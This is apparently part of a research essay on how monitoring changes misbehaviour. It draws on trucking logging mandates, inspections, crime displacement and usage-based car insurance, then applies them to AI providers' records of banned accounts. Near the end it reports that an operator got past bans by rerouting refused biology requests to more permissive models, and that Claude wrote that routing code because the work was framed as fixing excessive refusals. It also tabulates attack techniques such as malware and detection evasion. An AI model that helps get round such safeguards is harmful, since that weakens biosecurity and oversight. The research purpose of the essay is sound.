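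Truckers might make the shift because of how they are paid. Most drivers for hire earn more when they cover more miles. Suppose a driver earns 60 cents a mile, averages 55 miles per hour and used to drive 12 hours a day while logging 11. That driver covered 660 miles a day and earned $396. If the recorder holds the driver to 11 hours, the same speed yields 605 miles and $363. To earn the lost $33 in those 11 hours, the driver has to average 60 miles per hour.

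The device can add to the pressure. In an interview for *ELD Mandate* (Lockridge, 2022), Balthrop described a driver who rushes because the dashboard shows 20 minutes left in the day. Small carriers are also more exposed to delays. A large carrier can leave an empty trailer at a warehouse and collect a full one, while a driver with a single trailer has to wait while workers load it and the 14-hour window keeps running. The National Academies describe a related incentive among owner-operators who lease themselves and their trucks to bigger carriers. These drivers receive a higher rate because they cover the cost of the truck, so they can gain more by breaking safety rules.

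The mandate did not eliminate working-hours violations either. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an MH&L News article by the same three researchers, reports that the raw rate of intentional violations in inspections of independent owner-operators fell from 10.6 percent before the mandate to 6.0 percent under strict enforcement, then leveled off. The researchers suspected that inspections were too rare to deter the remaining violations. In Becker's terms, the recorder made violations easier to prove without making inspections more likely.

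Some truckers could legally avoid the recorder because the mandate exempts trucks with engines from before 2000. The University of Arkansas raised the possibility that some firms use old trucks for this reason. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration has kept the exemption, according to its *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026). Old trucks break down more often and burn more fuel, so avoiding the recorder this way has drawbacks, as does switching to a weaker AI model to avoid monitoring.

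### Did the mandate cause the unsafe driving?

The estimate depends on the assumption that small and large carriers would have changed in the same way without the mandate. The raw counts at least fit the researchers' explanation, since violations rose most among the carriers for which the mandate changed the most. From roughly the first eight months of 2017 to the same months of 2018, unsafe-driving violations by independent owner-operators rose from 248 to 356 a week, or 43 percent. They rose by 19 percent at carriers with two to six trucks and by 6.5 percent at the large carriers.

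Other events could produce the same pattern if they affected the smallest carriers most. For example, if a growing economy sent most of the extra freight to small carriers, their trucks would drive more miles and have more crashes. Scott and colleagues adjusted for national freight volume, the number of registered carriers and the number of inspections, and still found no improvement in small carriers' crashes relative to those of large carriers. These adjustments weaken the objection but do not fully answer it, because a national index does not measure which carriers took the extra freight.

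Better detection could also explain part of the rise. Inspectors can check an electronic log faster than a paper one. The Department of Transportation later told Congress that this left officials more time for other safety matters, according to *DOT*, a FreightWaves news article on the department's report. If they used some of that time to catch speeding, recorded speeding violations would rise even if nobody drove faster. The effect would be greatest for small carriers, whose inspections had involved the most paper. Crash counts don't have this problem because they don't depend on how inspectors spend their time.

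CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* reports a contrary finding from Steve Bryan, the head of the data firm Vigillo. He compared the eight months before April 1, 2018, with the eight months after it and found a "very dramatic decrease" in speeding violations across the industry. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because his "before" period included more than three months in which the mandate was already in force, and it covered autumn and winter while the "after" period covered spring and summer. It is also hard to infer much about single-truck carriers from an industry-wide total. In FMCSA data covering a longer period, the share of drivers with speeding violations rose slightly, from 4.45 percent in 2018 to 5.07 percent in 2023.

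Critics also argued that the researchers should have counted crashes caused by fatigue, since the mandate was supposed to reduce fatigue. Balthrop replied that such crashes are hard to identify and reflect only part of the mandate's effect on safety. Balthrop has the better argument for judging the mandate as a whole. If a driver avoids one crash by sleeping more but causes another by speeding, counting only fatigue crashes would make the mandate look like a success.

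Elking's later study, *Efficacy of Electronic Monitoring* (2022), also compared changes over time between groups, using road deaths as the measure. It found that the mandate did not reduce deaths and may have increased them. Deaths depend less than violations on what inspectors choose to record, so the study supports the pessimistic view of the mandate's effect on safety, though it cannot establish that speeding was the reason.

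The question may be hard to settle with newer data. The government changed the working-hours rules in September 2020, suspended them for some loads during the COVID-19 pandemic, and introduced a national database of drivers' drug and alcohol violations. The Department of Transportation told Congress that it could not separate the effects of these events from those of the mandate, but reported that the share of driver inspections with a working-hours violation fell from 1.19 percent in December 2017 to about 0.77 percent four years later.

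So the recorders clearly improved compliance with the rule they monitored. Unsafe driving by the smallest carriers probably increased, though perhaps by less than 26 percent. An increase in crashes is much less certain, but neither study found the large reduction the government had predicted.

### Carriers that adopted recorders early

An older federal study, FMCSA's *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014), was more encouraging. Virginia Tech researchers collected records from 11 carriers, some of which had installed recorders voluntarily. The records covered 82,943 crashes over 15.6 billion miles between 2008 and 2012. Trucks with recorders had 11.7 percent fewer crashes per mile than trucks without them, and about half as many working-hours violations.

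Most of the apparent conflict with the later findings disappears when one compares the same kind of crash. Scott and colleagues counted federally recordable crashes, which are broadly those in which someone dies, someone needs medical treatment away from the scene, or a vehicle has to be towed. For these crashes, the Virginia Tech researchers found a difference of only 1 percent, which was not statistically significant. They also found a 1 percent difference in fatigue-related crashes. Almost all of the benefit was in crashes too minor to be federally recordable.

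The researchers said they had too little data to detect an effect on serious crashes. This is a fair explanation for fatigue, where the plausible range was from a 20 percent reduction to a 22 percent increase. It is less convincing for recordable crashes, because there were nearly 9,000 of them and the range was narrower, from an 8 percent reduction to a 6 percent increase. The recorders might have prevented a few percent of serious crashes, but probably not 12 percent.

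Even the reduction in minor crashes may not have come from the recorders. The average combines carriers with very different results. At the carrier with the most recorders, trucks that had them crashed 5.3 times per million miles and trucks without them crashed 7.9 times. At another large carrier, the figures were 6.7 with recorders and 3.7 without. Before any statistical adjustment, trucks with recorders had more crashes per mile at three of the six carriers with trucks in both groups.

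Selection could produce differences in either direction. A carrier might put recorders in its newest trucks, or give them to the drivers it worries about most. The researchers excluded a twelfth carrier because it had tended to give recorders to new drivers, and they had no information about individual drivers at the other carriers. At one carrier, total crashes fell by 45 percent after it installed recorders, but at about the same time it had also begun relying more on statistical models to predict risk.

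The OOIDA Foundation's *Review of FMCSA’s Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of EHSRs* (2018) criticized how the researchers had recruited carriers. The foundation belongs to an association of owner-operators, who had the most to lose from the mandate, but its complaint has some merit. The researchers approached companies they already had relationships with, and most participants were large. They acknowledged that their results might not represent American trucking as a whole.

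The recorder may also have a different effect at a large company. Bryan credited the fall in speeding violations to telematics systems, which many carriers bought with their recorders and which can report a truck's speed to the office. A fleet driver who speeds to make up for lost hours may then have to explain it to a manager, whereas an owner-operator with one truck has no manager to answer to. If this is right, the voluntary adopters avoided some displacement because they monitored speed as well as working hours.

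### The cost of watching more

If misconduct moves to whatever nobody watches, regulators could watch that too. For speeding, they could go further and limit how fast a truck can travel. Balthrop warned that this could have side effects, such as drivers taking risks to pass when they get stuck behind two slow trucks. FMCSA and the federal car safety agency have since withdrawn a proposal to require speed limiters, on the grounds that trucks slower than the surrounding traffic are a hazard.

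Another option is to reduce the pressure that makes people look for ways to evade the rule. Scott and colleagues suggested more flexible working hours, so that a driver who loses time at a warehouse has less reason to rush. FMCSA has introduced two pilot programs to study whether giving drivers more control over their schedules improves safety. This approach resembles the lower revenue targets in Kenya. It would work for AI users who break a rule because the rule interferes with legitimate work, such as security researchers whose requests look like hacking, but it would have little effect on professional fraudsters.

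Broader monitoring also reduces drivers' privacy. In 2011, a federal appeals court struck down an earlier recorder rule because FMCSA had not dealt with the risk that companies would use the devices to harass drivers. The later mandate included protections against harassment, and some drivers reported that the recorders stopped dispatchers from pushing them to work illegal hours. But LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that the mandate also laid the groundwork for wider surveillance by employers. A company that the law has forced to buy a connected device for every truck can more easily add other kinds of tracking. Similarly, an AI provider could collect logs to detect misuse, and a business customer could later use them to judge how hard its staff are working.

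### The weeks after an inspection

Truckers also seem to take advantage of times when an inspection is unlikely. American inspectors tend to skip trucks that have passed recently, to avoid duplicating work. A truck that passes a thorough inspection without a critical violation can receive a decal that lasts up to three months. Inspectors will not check the truck again until the decal expires, so the driver knows that another inspection is unlikely before then.

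In *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?*, Liang (2023) linked the inspection and accident records of more than 23 million trucks from 1996 to 2018. Immediately after an inspection, a truck's accident rate rose by 44.6 percent, or 2.84 accidents per 100,000 trucks from a base of 6.37. The increase lasted at least two weeks, and some of it was detectable for up to a year. Liang estimated that it added up to 1,803 accidents a year.

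Drivers' behavior is a plausible explanation. Single-vehicle accidents, which usually result from the trucker's actions, increased. So did accidents linked to reckless driving and poor maintenance, such as loose cargo. In states where inspections were harder to predict, the increase was smaller, and in some cases accidents fell.

Comparing the days before an inspection with the days after could mislead. A truck that was wrecked last week cannot be at a weigh station today, so inspected trucks will have had unusually few serious accidents just before, and that alone would make the accident rate appear to jump. To check for this, Liang excluded trucks that had needed repairs after a serious accident, and concluded that the result held. There was also no trend in the two weeks before inspections, and randomly assigned fake inspection dates produced no jump.

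Even if the whole increase is real, abolishing inspections would not necessarily prevent 1,803 accidents a year. The prospect of an inspection may keep all trucks safer than they would otherwise be, including those that have just passed one. Liang's estimate measures the additional accidents that result from drivers knowing when they can relax.

The Georgian drivers, by contrast, knew after a monitored trip that an observer would return at some unknown time, and they kept about half of their improvement. These were different drivers facing different consequences, so the contrast proves little by itself, but Liang's comparison between states supports the same conclusion. An AI provider that applies stricter filters after a violation would do better not to reveal when it will lift them.

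### How often crime moves

Truckers changed what they did wrong and when, but criminologists have mostly studied whether crime moves to another place. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier in a particular setting, such as better locks, lighting and cameras. Researchers had checked for side effects 574 times. They observed displacement in 26 percent of those checks and the reverse in 27 percent, where crime also fell beyond what the measure had targeted. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits.

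Guerette and Bowers could estimate the net effect in thirteen of the evaluations. When crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the original place. For example, if a project prevents 100 burglaries on one estate but 30 more occur on the next, it has still prevented 70 overall.

Later reviews of policing reached similar conclusions. Bowers and colleagues (2011) pooled studies of extra policing in small areas and found that crime fell there and did not rise significantly, on average, in the surrounding streets. Braga and colleagues (2019) examined 65 studies of policing at crime hot spots and found that crime in nearby areas was more likely to fall than to rise.

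Displacement may be partial because moving takes effort. Many offenders act on opportunities they come across in familiar places, and some do not look for another when one disappears. Others may overestimate how far the new enforcement extends and also avoid neighboring streets. The uninformed minibus drivers in Georgia, who had no reason to think anyone was watching, did not respond this way.

These reviews probably miss some displacement. Researchers usually look for it in the area immediately around a project, so they would not notice a burglar who moved across town or took up card fraud. A comparison of neighboring streets would also miss a change like the truckers' shift from long hours to speeding.

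Changing AI providers is also easier than finding a new neighborhood to burgle, so the policing reviews cannot show that most AI misuse would stop if one provider monitored its users more closely. They do give reason to doubt that all of it would move to other providers, since many offenders who could have walked a few streets farther apparently did not.

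## Insurance records of drivers who chose to be monitored

The truckers had no choice about being monitored, but most drivers with usage-based insurance volunteer for it, so their better record can partly reflect who volunteers. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) used accident claims to estimate how much of the better record came from monitoring and how much from this selection.

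### Claims during and after monitoring

The data covered more than one million customers of a major American insurer in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. The insurer invited new customers to plug a recorder into their car for up to six months. Those who agreed got an immediate discount of about 5 percent and another at renewal, which averaged about 7 percent and depended on how they had driven. Bad driving could lead to a surcharge but rarely did. Customers knew that the recorder tracked mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, but they didn't know how much each one counted.

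The insurer monitored people only when they were new customers, so Jin and Vasserman could compare each volunteer's claims while the recorder was in the car with the same person's claims after it came out. They subtracted the change among unmonitored customers to remove the effect of anything that changes all drivers' claims as their policies age. They counted only liability claims, which arise when a driver is at least partly at fault in an accident with someone else. Drivers who want to protect a discount can't hide these accidents as easily as ones that involve only their own car.

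| Claims per 1,000 drivers in six months | First six months | Following year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who completed monitoring | 32 | 39 | +7 |
| Unmonitored drivers | 45 | 44 | −1 |

The volunteers' claims rose by 7 after the recorder was removed, while the other drivers' claims fell by 1, a difference of 8. Adjusting for the drivers' characteristics raises the difference to 9, so claims were 23 percent lower during the monitored period than after it. The volunteers used the recorder for an average of 142 of about 182 days. If the effect is proportional to time, a fully monitored six months would have 29.5 percent fewer claims. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary for general readers, gives 30 percent as the reduction during monitoring, but that is the scaled-up figure.

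Jin and Vasserman repeated the comparison for later periods, when nobody had a recorder, and the two groups' claims changed in the same way. This makes it unlikely that the volunteers' claims were following a different long-term trend. The volunteers could still have differed temporarily at the start, and the insurer had no claims data from before people joined. Someone who expects to drive very little for a few months might accept a recorder for that reason, and their claims would then rise after it was removed even if it had never affected their driving.

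Dropouts could also distort the result. About 27 percent of drivers who started monitoring did not finish, and nearly all of them left during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect. If those who finished happened to be driving unusually carefully at the time, their claims would have risen afterward even if monitoring had no effect. But when Jin and Vasserman included everyone who had started and adjusted for how long each person was monitored, the estimated effect grew. Crashes do not seem to have made people quit, since only 13 of more than 10,000 claims by monitored customers came within a week of the customer dropping out.

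### Changed behavior and selection

During the first six months, the volunteers had 14 fewer claims per 1,000 drivers than unmonitored drivers with similar characteristics. Changed behavior accounts for 9 of the 14. The other 5 reflect selection, because the volunteers were safer drivers even without the recorder, in ways the insurer could not see from their age, car, credit history or accident record.

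It is less certain how much safer the volunteers would have been than other drivers without monitoring. The figures in the table imply that they had 11 percent fewer claims after monitoring ended, while Jin and Vasserman's estimates, which use different samples and methods, range from 17 to 22 percent. Many volunteers were poor drivers. In the six months after monitoring, the best-scoring fifth of volunteers had 60 percent fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and the worst-scoring fifth had 40 percent more.

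The 64 percent figure counts only improvement that disappeared once the recorder was removed. If some people learned lasting habits from being monitored, their later claims would also be low, and the calculation would wrongly treat them as having been safer drivers from the start. Jin and Vasserman looked for such learning using drivers' earlier speeding violations and could not detect any, but the test is fairly indirect.

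*The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification* (Lee, Li and Liu, 2025) has better evidence on this point because it analyzes a year-long randomized experiment run by an insurer and a major Asian car rental company. Drivers reduced harsh driving while monitored. After monitoring ended, most kept part of the improvement, though some drove worse than before. If American drivers behave similarly, changed behavior explains somewhat more than 64 percent of the gap, and selection explains correspondingly less.

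Jin and Vasserman warned that their estimate probably exceeds the effect on an average driver, because people who refuse monitoring may be less able to change how they drive. Lee and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since the riskiest drivers in their experiment changed the most, while a driver who rarely brakes hard has little to improve. But their experiment studied rental customers, not people who had refused a recorder for their own car, and nobody has measured how those people drive when they have no choice about being monitored.

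The finding about risky drivers also creates a problem for anyone who uses a trial period to judge people. Suppose a careful driver brakes hard twice every 100 miles, watched or unwatched, while a careless one does so ten times when unwatched and four times when watched. The insurer sees the careless driver brake hard twice as often as the careful one, when the real difference is fivefold. Lee and colleagues found that this distortion substantially increased the number of drivers the insurer would misclassify. They suggested running a pilot study to measure how much different drivers change, and then correcting the scores.

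### Did the roads get safer?

Even if monitoring makes volunteers much safer drivers, it does little to reduce a country's total crashes when few people volunteer. Monitored policies made up less than 4 percent of the American market in 2014, according to one industry estimate. If 4 percent of drivers each had 30 percent fewer crashes, the total would fall by about 1.2 percent, assuming the monitoring never ended.

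Reimers and Shiller (2019) reported that usage-based insurance meaningfully reduced fatal accidents. They used public filings to date the start of each program in each state, and compared deaths on that basis. Jin and Vasserman, who had one insurer's own records, found that the dates for that insurer's program were up to four years too early in some states, largely because the insurer had run trials and development work before the launch. It is hard to credit recorders with a fall in deaths that begins before almost anyone has one. The claims data are more convincing evidence that monitoring can prevent accidents, but they do not show that it prevented many.

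An insurer gains financially when it attracts careful drivers from competitors, but this selection does not by itself prevent accidents, because those drivers would have been careful anyway. Jin and Vasserman estimated that the monitoring program was worth $13.30 a year for each driver in the market, counting the gains to customers and the insurer and subtracting its rivals' losses. When they removed the safer driving from the calculation, the value fell to $4.80.

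### Why most drivers refused

Across the states and years in the data, only about 10 to 20 percent of customers completed monitoring, even though many of the others would probably have saved money. *Mitigating moral hazard with usage-based insurance* (2024) notes that usage-based policies still had a single-digit share of the market as a whole, although standard theory predicts that insurers and customers will adopt any informative kind of monitoring.

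Jin and Vasserman estimated this reluctance in dollars. They calculated what each customer could expect to gain from monitoring, given the discounts and the customer's risk, and then how large a hidden cost would explain why so few accepted. For the average driver, this cost was $93, or about 12 percent of a year's premium. It was between $80 and $105 for half of all drivers, and ranged from $10 to $187 overall.

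The $93 combines the value drivers place on privacy with the effort of driving carefully, the nuisance of installing a device and hearing it beep, and any mistaken beliefs about how the program works. For example, a driver who wrongly expects a surcharge will refuse for a reason unrelated to being watched.

Risky drivers had two reasons to refuse monitoring. They expected a smaller discount, and they disliked monitoring more than safer drivers did. This pattern could start the unravelling that Peppet described, in which refusal comes to look like an admission of risky driving. That did not happen here, because so many safe drivers refused too. If 15 percent of customers complete monitoring and are 21 percent safer than the rest, the rest are only about 3 percent riskier than the average customer. An insurer that charged them much more would lose them to a competitor.

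The insurer charged drivers who refused monitoring nothing extra, partly because some state regulators dislike any price increase. Jin and Vasserman calculated that an insurer free to choose would have charged those drivers only 2.7 percent more. It would have done better to offer a 22 percent discount to drivers who accepted. Both changes together would have raised the share of all drivers in the market who were monitored from 3.0 to just 4.4 percent.

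### Fewer hard brakes, the same mileage

Insurance claims show that volunteers had fewer accidents, but not what they did differently. *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2019) used driving recordings from a major American insurer whose program lasted up to 26 weeks. By the end of six months, customers were braking hard 21 percent less often each day, while driving as many miles as in the first week. Younger drivers improved their scores more than older ones, and women more than men.

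Drivers may have changed their braking because it was easier to change than their mileage. The device beeped at each hard brake, so they knew immediately when they had done it, and leaving more space behind the car in front takes little effort. Driving fewer miles may mean giving up a job or a visit.

However, the recordings begin only when the driver plugs in the device. If customers cut their mileage by a tenth on the first day and kept it there, comparing week 1 with week 26 would show no change. The braking result likewise leaves out any immediate improvement. Jin and Vasserman's comparison includes immediate improvement, so the two studies measure different things, and 21 percent fewer hard brakes does not imply 21 percent fewer crashes.

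Braking has no unmonitored comparison group either, because a car without a recorder produces no data. Some of the decline could reflect bad drivers quitting, an objection that Cevolini, Morotti and colleagues (2024) raised in *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?*, noting that 15 percent of customers left in weeks 11 and 12. But Soleymanian and colleagues used statistical models that compare each driver with their own earlier driving, so a bad driver who leaves does not make the remaining drivers appear to improve. The average improvement among those who stayed could still be too high if people who were failing to improve were the most likely to leave.

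### A promise not to keep location data

In a later study of the same company's customers, *Privacy Concerns, Economic Benefits, and Consumer Decisions*, the three researchers studied what affects people's willingness to be monitored. They followed 135,540 new customers in 15 states from March 2012 to November 2014. About 30 percent accepted a recorder in return for a discount that averaged 12 percent and could reach 25 percent. This insurer promised never to raise anyone's price because of the recordings, which may help explain why acceptance was higher than in Jin and Vasserman's data.

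Of those who accepted, 64 percent stayed for the full six months. Only 4 percent left before day 75, when the insurer told customers what discount they had earned so far. From then on, they could remove the recorder and keep a smaller permanent discount, and another 15 percent left in the following two weeks. Many seem to have decided that a higher discount was not worth more months of beeping.

Soleymanian and colleagues estimated from these decisions that starting monitoring was as bad for the average customer as losing $151, and each further half-month as bad as losing $18. Over six months the total is about $370, four times Jin and Vasserman's figure.

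Much of the difference may come from how far ahead the researchers assumed drivers look, which was one year for Jin and Vasserman and five for Soleymanian and colleagues. The average customer in the later study paid $109 a month, so a 12 percent discount was worth about $80 over the second half of the first year and more than $700 by the end of the fifth. Knowingly turning down $700 implies a much stronger dislike of monitoring than turning down $80 does. If most people barely think about the fifth year, the higher estimate is too high. Neither estimate is precise enough to apply to another product.

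Changes in how much privacy drivers give up are more informative, because they can isolate the effect of privacy on drivers' choices. In June 2013 the insurer announced that it would stop storing customers' locations and would use the signal only as it arrived, to calculate speed, hard braking and trip summaries. The researchers estimated that acceptance of monitoring averaged 31.9 percent over the next 18 months and would have been 29.1 percent without the announcement, a relative increase of about 10 percent.

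The immediate change was smaller. Acceptance rose from 28.9 percent in April and May to 30.3 percent in June and July, compared with a rise from 27.4 to 27.8 percent in the same months of the previous year. That leaves about one percentage point for the new policy, an increase of 3 to 4 percent. The larger estimate of 10 percent depends on the researchers' model of how acceptance would have changed without the policy. Nearly all major insurers made a similar change at around the same time, so there was no unaffected company to check the model against. The promise probably attracted people, but 10 percent looks high.

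The additional volunteers were worse drivers. In the researchers' simulation, the average starting score fell from 64.6 to 63.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. If everyone who would have joined anyway still did, the newcomers must have averaged about 48. This fits Jin and Vasserman's finding that risky drivers dislike monitoring more. A promise that makes monitoring less intrusive attracts some of the drivers an insurer would most like to monitor.

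The opposite kind of news came in December 2013, when the retailer Target announced that thieves had taken the card details of as many as 40 million shoppers. Target had no connection to the insurer, but among monitored customers who had just learned their discount, the share who quit rose from 14.5 percent in the month before the announcement to 15.6 percent in the month after. A year earlier, it had fallen slightly between the same two months. New customers' willingness to accept a recorder did not change significantly.

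An increase of about one percentage point in a single month could have other causes, although the researchers still found it after adjusting for season, trend and driving scores. Even with the increase, customers were quitting less often than they had a year before. Those who quit gave up the recorder but kept the same policy and, in most cases, a partial discount.

### Money, feedback and warnings

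Recorders usually come with both a discount and feedback, so it is hard to tell from a study of an ordinary program which of them changes behavior. Jin and Vasserman could not separate the effect of the money from the effect of knowing that someone was watching. Soleymanian and colleagues' 2017 version of the braking study, *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, compared states by their insurance law. Premiums are typically higher in states where each driver's own insurer pays for injuries regardless of fault, so the same percentage discount is worth more there. Drivers in those states improved more, although they received the same feedback as everyone else. This suggests that the money mattered, though the states may also differ in traffic or other ways.

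A randomized trial, *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, tested the components separately. The table gives the change in handheld phone use compared with a control group, in seconds per hour of driving, with 95 percent ranges in brackets.

| What drivers received | During the trial | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | −22 (−51 to 6) | +14 (−23 to 51) |
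| Standard payment only | −18 (−46 to 10) | −1 (−36 to 34) |
| Feedback and standard payment | −38 (−69 to −8) | −11 (−46 to 23) |
| Feedback and a payment presented differently | −56 (−87 to −26) | −10 (−44 to 23) |
| The same, with the payment doubled | −42 (−72 to −13) | −12 (−45 to 22) |

Only the combinations of feedback and money clearly reduced phone use, and doubling the payment did not visibly help. Feedback or money alone may have had an effect too small for the trial to detect. After the trial ended, no group did clearly better than the control group. The researchers had to monitor every driver to measure phone use, so the trial shows what feedback and money add to monitoring, but not what monitoring does by itself.

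Drivers might have switched from holding the phone to talking hands-free, which would be fairly mild displacement. In the group that improved most, hands-free use rose by 8 seconds an hour, but the range was from a fall of 38 seconds to a rise of 54, so it is unclear from the trial whether drivers switched.

Other studies also found that improvements faded when the payments stopped. Cevolini and colleagues describe a Dutch-led field experiment from 2011 in which young drivers who earned discounts for keeping to the limit sped somewhat less while the discounts lasted, then went back to speeding. They also describe a study of 85 newly licensed American teenagers whose parents could check the recordings on a website. The parents rarely looked, and the teenagers' driving did not detectably change.

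Feedback to the driver can fail in the same way. Cevolini and colleagues examined an insurance app that scored driving but offered no financial reward, and found that the typical customer opened it once a week for 12 seconds. Customers who used it more tended to improve more, but they may already have wanted to drive better. Soleymanian and colleagues cite a study by Choudhary, Shunko and Netessine (2020) in which drivers who had just reviewed detailed feedback performed about 15 percent worse, on average, than drivers who had not, perhaps because people relax when they learn that they are doing well.

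Jin (2023), who also worked on the claims study, found that a simple warning had a more lasting effect. One text message about the risk of holding a phone while driving reduced handheld use by 15 percent, and the reduction persisted. Holding a phone made accidents more likely, but drivers did not do it more when they had more insurance, or less when the weather made it more dangerous. They seem not to have been weighing the risk. Their problem was inattention, and Becker's model of a calculating offender describes them poorly.

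### Which results apply to AI users

Most of the measured improvement in driving occurred when drivers were paid for it, and none of these insurance programs threatened drivers with anything comparable to a ban. The results may therefore apply better to granting access to restricted models, which resembles a reward, than to banning users. Jin and Vasserman thought that monitoring worked by letting drivers build a reputation that would lower their premiums for years. A security company that wants to use a restricted model for years has a similar reason to keep its record clean, but a fraudster who expects to use an account for a week does not.

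The 30 percent figure also describes only people who agreed to monitoring and completed it. AI providers monitor nearly everyone, including the kind of people who would have refused a recorder. Suppose that 15 percent of drivers volunteer and improve by 30 percent, and that the rest would improve by half as much if an insurer required them to be monitored. Compulsory monitoring would then reduce claims by about 17 percent. The true figure could be higher if the riskiest people change most, as in the rental experiment. It could be much lower if they look for ways around the device, as some truckers did.

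Even volunteers who improve may differ from other people in temperament. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper about insuring frontier AI, notes that people who buy more insurance against natural disasters tend to take more precautions, apparently because they are worriers. People who accept monitoring may also be more cautious than others. A provider that compares customers in a voluntary program with everyone else could easily mistake that caution for an effect of the program.

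The same selection probably occurs among AI users. Risky drivers disliked monitoring more than safe ones, and an AI user with a fraud to hide has a stronger reason to dislike it than a driver who brakes too late. But when the insurer lost driving data from some customers after the Target breach, those customers stayed insured and it still recorded their claims. A consumer who refuses an AI provider's monitoring has to leave, and the provider can no longer see any misuse.

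Business customers who can ask for zero data retention are more like the drivers, because they can choose whether to be monitored. The insurance figures are another reason to think a provider would learn little from such a request, since drivers who turned down a recorder were hardly riskier than the insurer's average customer.

The feedback results apply best to people who break an AI provider's rules through carelessness. A single text message had a lasting effect on inattentive drivers, so a clear warning might work as well as a penalty for these users.

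Jin and Vasserman also examined a rule requiring the insurer to share its recordings with competitors. Under the most profitable pricing, the rule would reduce the monitored share of the market from 4.4 to 3.4 percent, because rivals could lure away the safe drivers whom the insurer had paid to identify. This objection to sharing is weak for AI, because a provider does not make money from knowing who its worst users are and would be happy for competitors to refuse them too. Sharing a list of those users would still expose any innocent people on it.

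The insurer's promise about location data would be harder for an AI provider to copy, because the insurer needed each location only for a moment, to calculate a score, while account-level monitoring depends on stored conversations. A provider might still persuade more businesses to accept monitoring by limiting who can read the stored data, for example by using the designs that keep it in the customer's own cloud storage. If businesses respond as the drivers did, those persuaded this way would include some that most need monitoring.

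## What AI providers' records of banned accounts show

After an AI provider closes an account, it usually sees nothing more of the user unless they come back and the provider recognizes them. The best evidence about what misusers do under monitoring comes from a few reports by Anthropic and OpenAI on people they caught. Some of those people returned or moved to another model, but the reports don't show how common this is.

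### 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators found the accounts. The study includes only accounts with enough detail to classify what the person was doing. The sample therefore probably leans toward people who used Claude heavily, since someone who is banned the same day they ask for one piece of malware leaves little to classify.

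The researchers matched a summary of each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' methods. They recorded 13,873 observations, and the median account used 16 techniques. The table lists some of the most common uses and one rare one. The malware figure comes from Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the same study.

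| What people used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of the banned users wanted help preparing an attack, and few used the model to work inside a network they had already broken into. Four-fifths used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so a provider that watched only its chatbot could have missed most of them. Amateurs were hard to tell from experts because the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. This matters for deterrence because amateurs are probably easier to scare off.

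Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and how much damage resulted or could have resulted. Multiplying these instead would have given a zero to someone who wrote working malware but had no known victim. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

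The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Some of the change in behavior looks real. Use of Claude to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent, and phishing fell by 8.6 percent. But these shifts are small compared with the jump of 22.6 percentage points, and the median number of techniques stayed at 16. Many accounts may have scored just below the medium-risk line in the first half and just above it in the second. The score also depends partly on what the model contributed, and Anthropic released more capable models during the year. The same person making the same request could have scored higher in the second half because the model gave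 a better answer.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above could also rise without many more dangerous people. If 500 of the 832 accounts came from the first half and 332 from the second, the number at medium risk or above would have risen only from about 168 to 186, and most of the change in the share would come from a drop in low-risk accounts. Monitoring could cause that drop if people with easy tasks moved to unmonitored models. The fall in phishing is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence.

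Next year's comparison will be even harder because Anthropic is adjusting its detection to look for the techniques that go with high scores. It should therefore find more high-risk accounts even if attackers don't change what they do.

### Four cases after a refusal or a ban

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and says they are not typical. OpenAI publishes similar collections. A few of the cases continue after the first refusal or ban.

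In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network that supplied access, and told the other affected AI companies, but the operator returned within days. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

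The platform had already been sending a competitor's model some requests that Claude would refuse. After the bans, the operator changed it to send biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator presented the work as a fix for excessive refusals. The bans delayed the operator by a few days, and the refusals removed Claude from the most sensitive part of the work. The research continued, and Anthropic could not observe how much the other models helped.

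OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the second case. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the user went quiet. At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

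OpenAI found posts online that matched the user's report. They had almost no audience, and the most-viewed meme on one site had 108 views. The refusal may not be why, because social media companies had also removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, according to the report. Campaigns of this kind also often fail anyway.

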